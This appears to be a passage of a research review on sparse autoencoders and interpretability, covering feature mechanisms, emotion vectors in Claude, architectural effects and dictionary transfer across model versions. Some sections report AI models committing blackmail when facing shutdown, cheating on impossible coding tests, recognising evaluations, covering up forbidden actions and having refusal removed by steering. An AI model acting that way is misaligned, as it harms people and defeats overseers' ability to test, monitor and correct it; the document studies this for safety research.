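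which is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. Several heads with different offsets narrow down the number. The model holds this estimate and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, and a linear rule on the two is enough to decide whether to break the line.

Deleting the six-dimensional space made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the count of 42 at the end of one prompt with the average activation for other counts. Changing only those six dimensions altered where the model broke the line.

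The result resembles what Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Ten features for a curve in six dimensions is far more compact than what they found in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shapes and dictionaries also differ, so the compactness may have little to do with Claude.

Features were useful here mainly for finding the mechanism. The team first tried to work without them and made little progress, because it was looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. After using features to find the right quantities, the team could describe the mechanism more simply with the curve than with a long list of features and their connections. Moving from features to the curve took a lot of researchers' time, and it depended on knowing that the relevant variable was a number.

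*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the experiment on open models. Its SAEs also had features that peaked at particular positions in the line, though the automatic labels for these features often failed to describe their role in counting. Larger models were not always better at predicting line breaks.

### Eyes in prose, code and keyboard art

Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature that was active on both text and photographs. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether features are also active on pictures made of text. They used ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into an image, and SVG, a code format that describes an image as a list of shapes. They removed any comments that named the parts.

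An SAE on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku had a feature for eyes that was active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the characters that represent eyes in an ASCII face, and on the circles that represent eyes in an SVG face. Features of this kind, including ones for mouths, ears, dogs and cats, appeared in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These features depended on what came earlier in the text. An @ sign activated the eye feature only after a few characters had outlined a head. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the eye feature no longer activated. A transformer processes text in order, so nothing before the eyes indicated that they belonged to a face. In a drawing of a dog, moving the mouth's code away from the eyes made a mouth feature most active on the red collar.

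The team then asked the base version of Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face similar to an SVG smiley while they steered it with features chosen by their activity on ordinary sentences. Turning down a "say smile" feature gave a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths, and turning up a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. This is good evidence that text and drawings share features, although the note gives examples rather than success rates.

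Features that promoted a word in the output steered the drawings better than features that recognized the same thing in the input. A label such as "smile" can fit both kinds, so a researcher can't tell from the label which feature will work.

### Predicting which features will steer

In a May 2026 note, Anthropic looked for a way to predict whether suppressing a feature would change Claude's answer. It used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of later layers. When Claude was asked the colour of grass, two features activated that both seemed to mean "green", judging by the text that activated them most and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change it.

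The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The first was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for hex codes, the six-character colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing the second feature did change the answer when the question was about the hex code for green, and the model gave the code for blue instead.

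The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one steered the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the place of the correct one as

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one averages 0.5. Given only the text on which each feature was most active, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promoted lowered the score to 0.446, while adding its strongest later connections instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three, Opus scored 0.355. The usual evidence for labelling a feature was barely better than guessing, and the connections helped somewhat. The test used only ten groups, chosen because their features were hard to tell apart, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

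The same method picked out a feature for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the fictional test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several desperation features, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it. Turning up that feature made the model commit blackmail, while turning up the others did not.

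### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had already tested desperation in a different Claude model, without using an SAE, in a larger study titled *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They explored dictionary features at the start of the project, but got their main results from averaged activations.

Researchers chose 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each. They averaged the residual stream over each story, starting from the 50th token. To get the vector for an emotion, they took the average over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion. This method takes much less compute than training an SAE, but it can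 find only concepts that researchers think to name.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, changing the Tylenol dose in a message from safe to dangerous increased activity along the "terrified" vector in later layers. The vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, including those of users and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to Claude and did not find one. They stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

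Steering with the vectors had large effects on behaviour. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the model committed blackmail 22% of the time. The researchers added or subtracted an emotion vector with 5% of the typical length of an activation:

| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65% under strong subtraction to about 10% under strong addition. Text written under desperation steering often showed no sign of emotion, so someone reading only the model's reasoning could have missed the cause.

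Positive and negative emotions sometimes had the same effect. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it. Strong anger also reduced it, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with. Positive emotions could also make behaviour worse. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users inappropriately, while subtracting them made it harsher.

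Researchers used different methods to find the "desperate" vector in Sonnet 4.5 and the desperation feature in Haiku 4.5, but both had the same kind of effect. This makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method. It also means the blackmail result doesn't depend on having a dictionary.

### From single tokens to whole conversations

Anthropic has also changed how it trains SAEs. In the October 2025 note, its researchers initialized feature directions based on real activations instead of purely random numbers. For an SAE with 524,000 features trained on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 without post-training, this reduced L0 by about 17% and squared error by about 4%. The gains for crosscoders were much smaller.

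The number of features is the harder problem for people who examine conversations. An SAE with an L0 of 100 produces 50,000 feature activations for a 500-token reply, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic described a turn-averaged SAE from its Fellows programme, which is trained on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant). The same reply then has about 100 active features.

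The researchers tested this on an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, rather than on Claude. In one example, the model incorrectly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared turn-averaged features with ordinary ones more broadly. Given only the features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often revealed exact words. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They may therefore be better for a first look at a long conversation but worse for finding the passage that matters.

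This work grew out of safety testing. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests and their results. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card, its researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, because examining every active feature was unwieldy. They looked for general tendencies such as distress or evaluation awareness (the model representing its situation as a test).

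Evaluation awareness can make good test results misleading. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 never committed blackmail in the emotion study's scenario because it was too aware of being tested, so Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of the Haiku 4.5 card for a similar reason. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said the model had often stated that it was being tested and probably recognized the tests even when it didn't say so. Such unstated awareness is hard to detect from text alone, which is one reason to look for it in activations.

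### What outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic's change of priorities

As with Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic has not published the weights, architecture or dictionaries used for these results. Outsiders can give multiple-choice questions to a Claude model they have access to and count the wrong answers, but they cannot test whether the refuse-and-redirect feature is accurately named or whether suppressing some other feature would have restored accuracy just as well.

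Outside researchers can try the methods on other models, as the counting study's successors did. The emotion vectors would be easy to compute for Llama, since they require only stories and access to activations. Evidence from open models is harder to apply to Claude. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) discusses Goodfire's recent work on individual neurons and points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether such techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures.

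On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's shift was already visible in its October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, which reported on the Jacobian lens, a way of reading words from activations without an SAE.

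Lindsey's main reason is that safety teams need interpretability now, to catch misaligned behaviour and predict how training will affect it. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which may become less informative as models reason more internally. Lindsey says that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

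Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that explaining such cases often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the team has recently put significant effort into investigating them.

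## How a model's architecture affects the dictionary

Open language models differ in their MLP and attention blocks, normalization and tokenizers, and these differences affect what an SAE or transcoder has to reproduce. Most comparisons involve models that also differ in size and training data. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that retrain one model with a single part changed, but researchers have done this for only a few parts. Anthropic has not published Claude's architecture, so nobody outside the company can attribute a difference between a Claude dictionary and a Llama dictionary to a particular design choice.

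### Gated neurons

A traditional MLP neuron takes one dot product with its input and passes it through a function such as ReLU, which never gives a negative value. Llama and Qwen models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two dot products, with a "gate" vector $\mathbf{g}$ and an "up" vector $\mathbf{u}$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

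SiLU is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$, with a shallow dip below zero in between. The neuron adds $a$ times its output direction to the residual stream, so a negative $a$ moves the stream in the opposite direction.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded the four combinations of signs separately for neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model. One neuron in the last layer has an output direction that promotes the word "again". The values below are for invented inputs of size 2 and 3, and the last column describes the text on which that neuron activated most strongly.

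| Gate | Up | Value | Strongest examples for the "again" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | +5.3 | No clear pattern |
| +2 | −3 | −5.3 | Next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| −2 | +3 | −0.7 | No clear pattern |
| −2 | −3 | +0.7 | "Again" is a likely next word |

The second combination occurred 67.7% of the time and the last 17.3%. A tool that collected only the largest positive values would have shown the first row and missed the one that explains the neuron. Some gated neurons are easier to interpret. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) examined 12 models and found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to detect the same concept.

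An SAE on the residual stream receives only the sum of what the neurons add, so the gate affects it indirectly. A transcoder has to reproduce the whole MLP block's output, using features that are usually zero or positive and grow in proportion to their input. It would need at least two such features to copy a neuron whose positive and negative values both matter. It would also have to approximate a curve, because doubling both of a gated neuron's dot products roughly quadruples its value when the gate is large and positive. *Llama Scope* trained its transcoders on the block's inputs and outputs without modelling the gate. It is unclear whether this reduces accuracy much, because no open suite includes transcoders for gated and ungated versions of the same model.

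Researchers who study neurons directly look at both their highest and lowest values. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their influence when their values were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### Normalization and activation size

Before each attention or MLP block, Llama rescales the residual stream with RMSNorm. For a stream $\mathbf{h}$ of $n$ numbers,

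$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}$$

followed by a learned scale for each coordinate. The block therefore receives the direction of the stream but not its length. Every block adds its output to the stream, and nothing in this design forces the total to stay small. *Gemma Scope* (2024) notes that activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and positions in a model.

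An SAE's loss depends on the length of the activations. If they become ten times longer, the squared error grows a hundredfold, but an L1 penalty grows only tenfold. The same $\lambda$ then has a tenth of the effect relative to the squared error, so more features stay active. *Llama Scope* corrects for this with a scaling constant for each position in the model, as does *Gemma Scope*. *Llama Scope* transcoders take their input after RMSNorm, so they receive what the MLP block receives, while its residual-stream SAEs have to reproduce lengths that the next block will discard.

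Normalization affects steering too. Adding a vector of length 10 can greatly change the direction of a stream of length 20 but barely changes the direction of one of length 1,000. Steering strengths are therefore easier to compare as a fraction of the typical activation length, which is how Sofroniew and colleagues set them for Claude.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

One constant per layer can't correct for differences between tokens. In many models, the first token has a few coordinates, called massive activations, that are far larger than anything else in the residual stream. They reach about 400 in Llama-3.2-1B, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026).

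Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends entirely to itself, and each early attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever the prompt. This moves its activation towards a particular direction $\mathbf{s}$. One or two early MLP blocks then respond to that direction with an output of roughly $c\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$ in a few coordinates, where $c$ is very large. The square arises because a gated neuron multiplies two factors. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers until a late block cancels them. In every model tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, so the cause is mostly the token's position rather than its meaning. Full stops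 and line breaks sometimes produce them too.

After RMSNorm, the few huge coordinates dominate the others, so the next attention block receives nearly the same input for all these tokens and computes nearly the same key for each. Many attention heads learn to give such a token most of their attention by default, which makes it an attention sink.

Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models to test how design choices affect massive activations and attention sinks. Adding a second RMSNorm at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with sinks, from 46.0% to 44.7%, so attention sinks don't require massive activations. The added RMSNorm also slightly improved the model's text prediction. Replacing SwiGLU with an ungated MLP still produced a largest activation of 3,369, which shows that gating isn't necessary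 for massive activations.

An SAE trained with squared error has a strong incentive to get these tokens right. Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens. For 999 of them the squared distance from the average activation is 100, and for one first token it is 1,000,000. The total is

$$999 \times 100 + 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}099{,}900$$

An SAE that copies the first token perfectly but captures only half of the variation in the ordinary tokens leaves 49,950 units of variation unexplained and scores 95.5%. If it captured nothing about the ordinary tokens, it would still score 90.9%. A 1% error in the first token's length adds as much unexplained variation as missing an ordinary token completely.

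*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures this effect in real models. If one direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is the reported figure multiplied by $1/(1-w)$. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the variance left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. How much the direction holds depends on which tokens the researchers include:

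| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem for Llama in its usual setup, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B or for Llama without the start token.

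The outliers also make some features unreliable. One feature along $(1,0)$ can represent a dominant component of 100 in that direction at strength 100. Two features along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ can represent it equally well at strength 70.7 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK allows either solution as long as there are features to spare, so separate training runs produce different ones. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because the penalty is 100 for one feature and 141 for two. The researchers took the 50 features whose removal most increased the model's loss and checked how many had a close match in a second run. For TopK, the share was 56% on Llama-3.1-8B and 6% on Qwen-2.5-7B. For ReLU with an L1 penalty, it was 97% on both. Since the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used ReLU with L1 and the *Llama Scope* ones used TopK, features could look more stable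 in one family than the other because of the training method alone.

One adjustment is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. This raised the share of matching top features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. It reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% on the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also made the labels of the top features less accurate.

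Other SAEs are trained without the outlier tokens. The *Llama Scope* dictionaries, trained without start and end tokens, show almost no gap between the reported error and the error outside the dominant direction. *Qwen-Scope* discards activations with extremely large norms and reports that they occur mostly on first tokens. SAEs trained this way reconstruct outliers badly because their training data contained none. In a test on Qwen-2.5-7B, inserting such an SAE at every token raised the model's prediction loss to 2.87, compared with 2.50 for an ordinary SAE. Other tokens rely on the first one as an attention sink, which fits an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that replacing first-token activations with reconstructions did unusual damage even when the reconstructions looked accurate. Users of a filtered dictionary are probably better off leaving the outlier activations unchanged.

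It is not publicly known whether Claude has massive activations. Templeton and colleagues reported that their sparse autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. If the actual figure was close to that minimum, no well-reconstructed direction can have held much more than 65% of the variance. But the lack of a more dominant direction could be due to the model's design or to how Anthropic prepared the activations.

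### Shared attention keys, tokenizers and width

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. The full-attention layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have 16 query heads and two key-value heads, according to *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), so eight query heads share each key-value head. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and output, and an SAE on the attention output or the residual stream needs no change. The sharing matters more for a dictionary trained on the keys, as in *S³-Attention* (2026), because editing one key feature would alter the attention scores of all eight heads. This follows from the design, but neither paper measures how sharing affects features. The issue doesn't arise in circuit-tracing methods that hold attention patterns fixed.

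Tokenizer vocabularies also vary in size, from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,256 in Llama 3 and 151,936 in Qwen3. A larger vocabulary can cover more words with a single token, so the same passage may take fewer tokens. This makes L0, the average number of active features per token, a poor basis for comparing models. If one model uses 100 tokens for a passage and another uses 130, an L0 of 50 means 5,000 feature activations in the first and 6,500 in the second.

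To compare features across models on the same text, researchers have to find places where the tokens line up. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extend a window in each model until all the windows contain the same text, then take the activation at the last token. If one model splits a word as "inter" and "pretability" and another as "interpret" and "ability", the first usable point is the end of the word. They trained one dictionary on Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models of about a billion parameters, with a separate encoder and decoder for each because their activations have different widths. They also rescaled each model's feature values before choosing which features would be active, so that the model with the largest activations didn't dominate. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the variance explained by separate SAEs, so these differences in design don't rule out a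 common set of features.

Researchers usually set the size of a dictionary as a multiple of the activation's width. A dictionary of 32,768 features is 8 times the width of Llama-3.1-8B but 16 times that of Qwen3-1.7B. The multiple for Claude 3 Sonnet isn't known. Choosing a multiple is a matter of convention, and nobody has shown that different models need the same one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

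Activation width is an especially poor indicator of parameter count in a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, but its activations are 2,048 numbers wide, the same as in Qwen3-1.7B. Most of its parameters are in the experts, 128 parallel MLP blocks in each layer. A small network called the router picks eight experts for each token and sets the weights for summing their outputs. *Qwen-Scope* offers dictionaries up to 64 times the activation width for mixture-of-experts models, compared with 16 times for ordinary models.

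Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million features on the summed output of the experts. If expert $j$ has router weight $r_j$ and output $\mathbf{y}_j$, the value of an active feature with encoder vector $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ splits exactly into one part per expert:

$$f = \sum_j r_j\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j) + b$$

At layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, although the largest router weight averaged 23%. For 85% of features, only one or two experts each accounted for at least a fifth of the average contribution. Features associated with one expert mostly concerned Java and Android, and those associated with another concerned web pages. Counting how often the router selects each expert would have missed much of this, since a selected expert may contribute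 very little to a given feature.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary and used the model's router to select which eight to use. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1% for a version with the same number of features organized by the router's ranking instead of the expert's identity. The gap was wider for transcoders, which predict the outputs from the block's input (43.2% against 34.7%).

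Part of the advantage may come from geometry, since each expert can write to at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions. Knowing the expert therefore narrows down the possible outputs before any training. Bistras and Johnson trained on only ten million tokens and did not test whether the features were easier to understand or how well the model worked with the reconstructed outputs.

### Recurrent models

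Some newer models replace much or all of their attention with recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every token. Qwen3.5 models mix attention with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 is recurrent throughout. Like transformers, these models have a residual stream, so ordinary SAEs work on them, and researchers have matched some features between Mamba and transformers. But a residual-stream SAE can't directly edit what a layer writes to its memory.

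In Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix $S$. At each token the layer updates it using a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t\,\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{k}_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{v}_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks the memory's old contents, and the bracketed term erases part of what was stored under keys similar to the new one. The last term writes the new key-value pair with strength $\beta_t$. At later tokens, the model reads the memory with a query, which retrieves the values whose keys are similar to the query.

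Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained SAEs whose features have the same form as a write to the model's memory, the product of a key-like vector and a value-like vector. For memory of the size used in Qwen3.5-0.8B, each feature takes 256 numbers instead of the 16,384 in an unrestricted matrix. To test the features, Young replaced one of the model's own writes with the strongest active feature and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original. Replacing the write changed the probabilities less than deleting it did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, and the equivalent test on Mamba-2 gave 88.1%.

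Deletion is an easy baseline to beat, though. The matching form also made no difference in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where a standard SAE did equally well once Young reduced its features to the same form (91.4% against 91.3%). It helped in Mamba-2 (82.9% against 76.3%), but in RWKV-7, another recurrent model, both methods were near chance.

Young also derived a formula that predicts how an added write changes a later word's score by multiplying how much of the write survives fading, how well its key matches the later query, and how strongly its value favours the word. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation in measured effects for the typical feature tested in Qwen3.5-0.8B, but it failed on Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen3.5-4B. On the 4B model, inserting a feature beat deletion only 48% of the time, even though that model's SAE reconstructed the memory more accurately than the smaller model's did.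 Young suggests training directly on how well features match individual writes, since accurate reconstruction of the whole memory evidently didn't ensure a good match.

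## Using one dictionary on base, chat and fine-tuned versions

Most open models come in several versions: a base model, a chat version, and versions that other groups fine-tune for medicine, code or other purposes. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to train one set and use it on every version.

To test whether an SAE trained on one version of a model works on another, researchers run it unchanged on the other version's activations and measure the variance explained and the rise in prediction loss. Good scores mean the old feature directions can still rebuild the new activations, but individual features may now be active on different things, so researchers also have to compare the features themselves.

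### Reconstruction usually carries over

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used general text to train one SAE on a middle layer of the base version of Mistral-7B and another on the chat version. They then applied each SAE to the other version.

| SAE trained on | Run on | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
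| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

The base SAE did almost as little damage to the chat model's predictions as the chat model's own SAE, although it used more features and captured less variance. The chat SAE transferred less well to the base model, where it raised loss more than twice as much as the base model's own SAE did.

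These scores exclude unusually large activations (fewer than 1% of the total, mostly at start tokens and line breaks) because neither SAE could reconstruct the other model's outliers. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed this and made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Transfer also worked on a small Qwen model but failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount.

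The Fudan team ran its residual-stream SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 4,000 real chat histories. The SAEs worked at every layer except the last. At layer 15, the reconstruction raised the chat model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model on web text. *Llama Scope* doesn't treat the smaller rise as a better fit, since reconstruction errors may affect the prediction of chat replies less. On long documents, the SAEs used 55 features per token instead of the usual 50.

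The chat test changed both the model and the text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the two effects separately using base SAEs for six models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Switching from web text to conversations had the larger effect, raising the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base to the chat model added another 2–3%. For Qwen2.5 models, both switches raised it very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

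### Whether the same features are active

SAEs may transfer because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. A small course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found that transfer to coding and maths models tracked how similar the activations stayed. But Galichin and colleagues found that on 13–17% of tokens, the base and chat activations pointed in clearly different directions (a cosine similarity below 0.9). On those tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the SAE had captured some of what fine-tuning changed.

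They then divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, which gave values between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features active per token, the two versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. The low overlap is weak evidence by itself, because they had selected tokens on which the models differed. It also can't show whether a feature kept its meaning.

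Galichin and colleagues' experiment on refusal is more convincing. It examined a question similar to one Anthropic had left open about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was whether post-training created the model's refusal mechanism or extended an existing one. Galichin and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE trained only on the base model. They picked the 64 features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined their directions to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

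When the researchers instead chose the 64 features by their activity in the base model, removing them left about 70% of responses safe and adding them caused almost no refusals. Only five features were in both groups. The base model's dictionary therefore already had directions that could control refusal, but the base model used mostly different ones on harmful requests. The researchers did not repeat this experiment on Llama.

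### New dictionaries for a reasoning model

A larger change in training may justify a new dictionary. The company DeepSeek made a smaller reasoning model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. In February 2025, the Fudan team released Llama Scope R1, a set of SAEs for the smaller model. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025) hosts them online, where users can browse the features and the text that activates them.

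Each dictionary reads the residual stream and has 32,768 features, the same number as the smaller *Llama Scope* dictionaries. The team trained some on 400 million tokens of general text and 400 million of worked mathematics, and Neuronpedia also lists versions trained on 800 million tokens of mathematics alone. Both kinds read the same model, so any differences between them come from the dictionaries' training rather than Llama's. One feature in a mathematics-only dictionary is labeled as relating to expressions with variables and constants, while one in a mixed dictionary is labeled as relating to web addresses.

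### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

An SAE trained on the base model has no feature for a concept that exists only in the chat model. A crosscoder can learn such a feature because it trains on both models at once. Anthropic researchers proposed this use of crosscoders in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the original training method often made features shared by both models look unique to the chat model.

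The crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and computes one value $f_j$ for each feature. It then rebuilds the two activations with separate decoders:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature doesn't help rebuild the base model's activations, training should shrink its base decoder vector to zero. The relative norm difference measures this:

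$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the feature belongs only to the base model, 1 means it belongs only to the chat model, and 0.5 means its two decoder vectors are equally long. Minder and colleagues label features with values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those with values of 0.9 or above as chat-only.

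The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty of $\lambda f_j(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ for each feature. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. Its $\Delta$ should be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}) = 0.83$. Now set $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, and let $c$ and $b$ be the lengths of the chat and base decoder vectors. With squared error, training minimizes

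$$(3-c)^2 + 2c \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-b)^2 + 2b$$

which gives $c = 2$ and $b = 0$. The measured $\Delta$ is then 1, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model has it at a third of the strength. This is the same shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs, but here it removes the weaker copy completely.

The L1 penalty also allows a second error. A crosscoder can replace one shared feature with a base-only copy and a chat-only copy that are active together. The reconstruction and the total penalty stay the same, so training does not favor the shared feature.

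To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of the feature's chat decoder vector that best fits each model's activations. Dividing the base multiple by the chat multiple gives a ratio near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the example, the decoder vector has length 2, so the best multiples are 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model. Their ratio, 1/3, is the true ratio of strengths.

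They also changed the training method to BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature contributions across a batch of inputs. This holds the average number of active features constant but lets individual inputs use more or fewer. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long decoder vectors, and two copies of a feature use up two of the limited places for active features, where a shared feature would use one. The table counts a chat-only label as false if the ratio was above 0.6.

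| Base and chat pair | Training | Labelled chat-only | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | L1 | 2,442 | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | L1 | 1,844 | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 3,176 | 67.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 0.7% |

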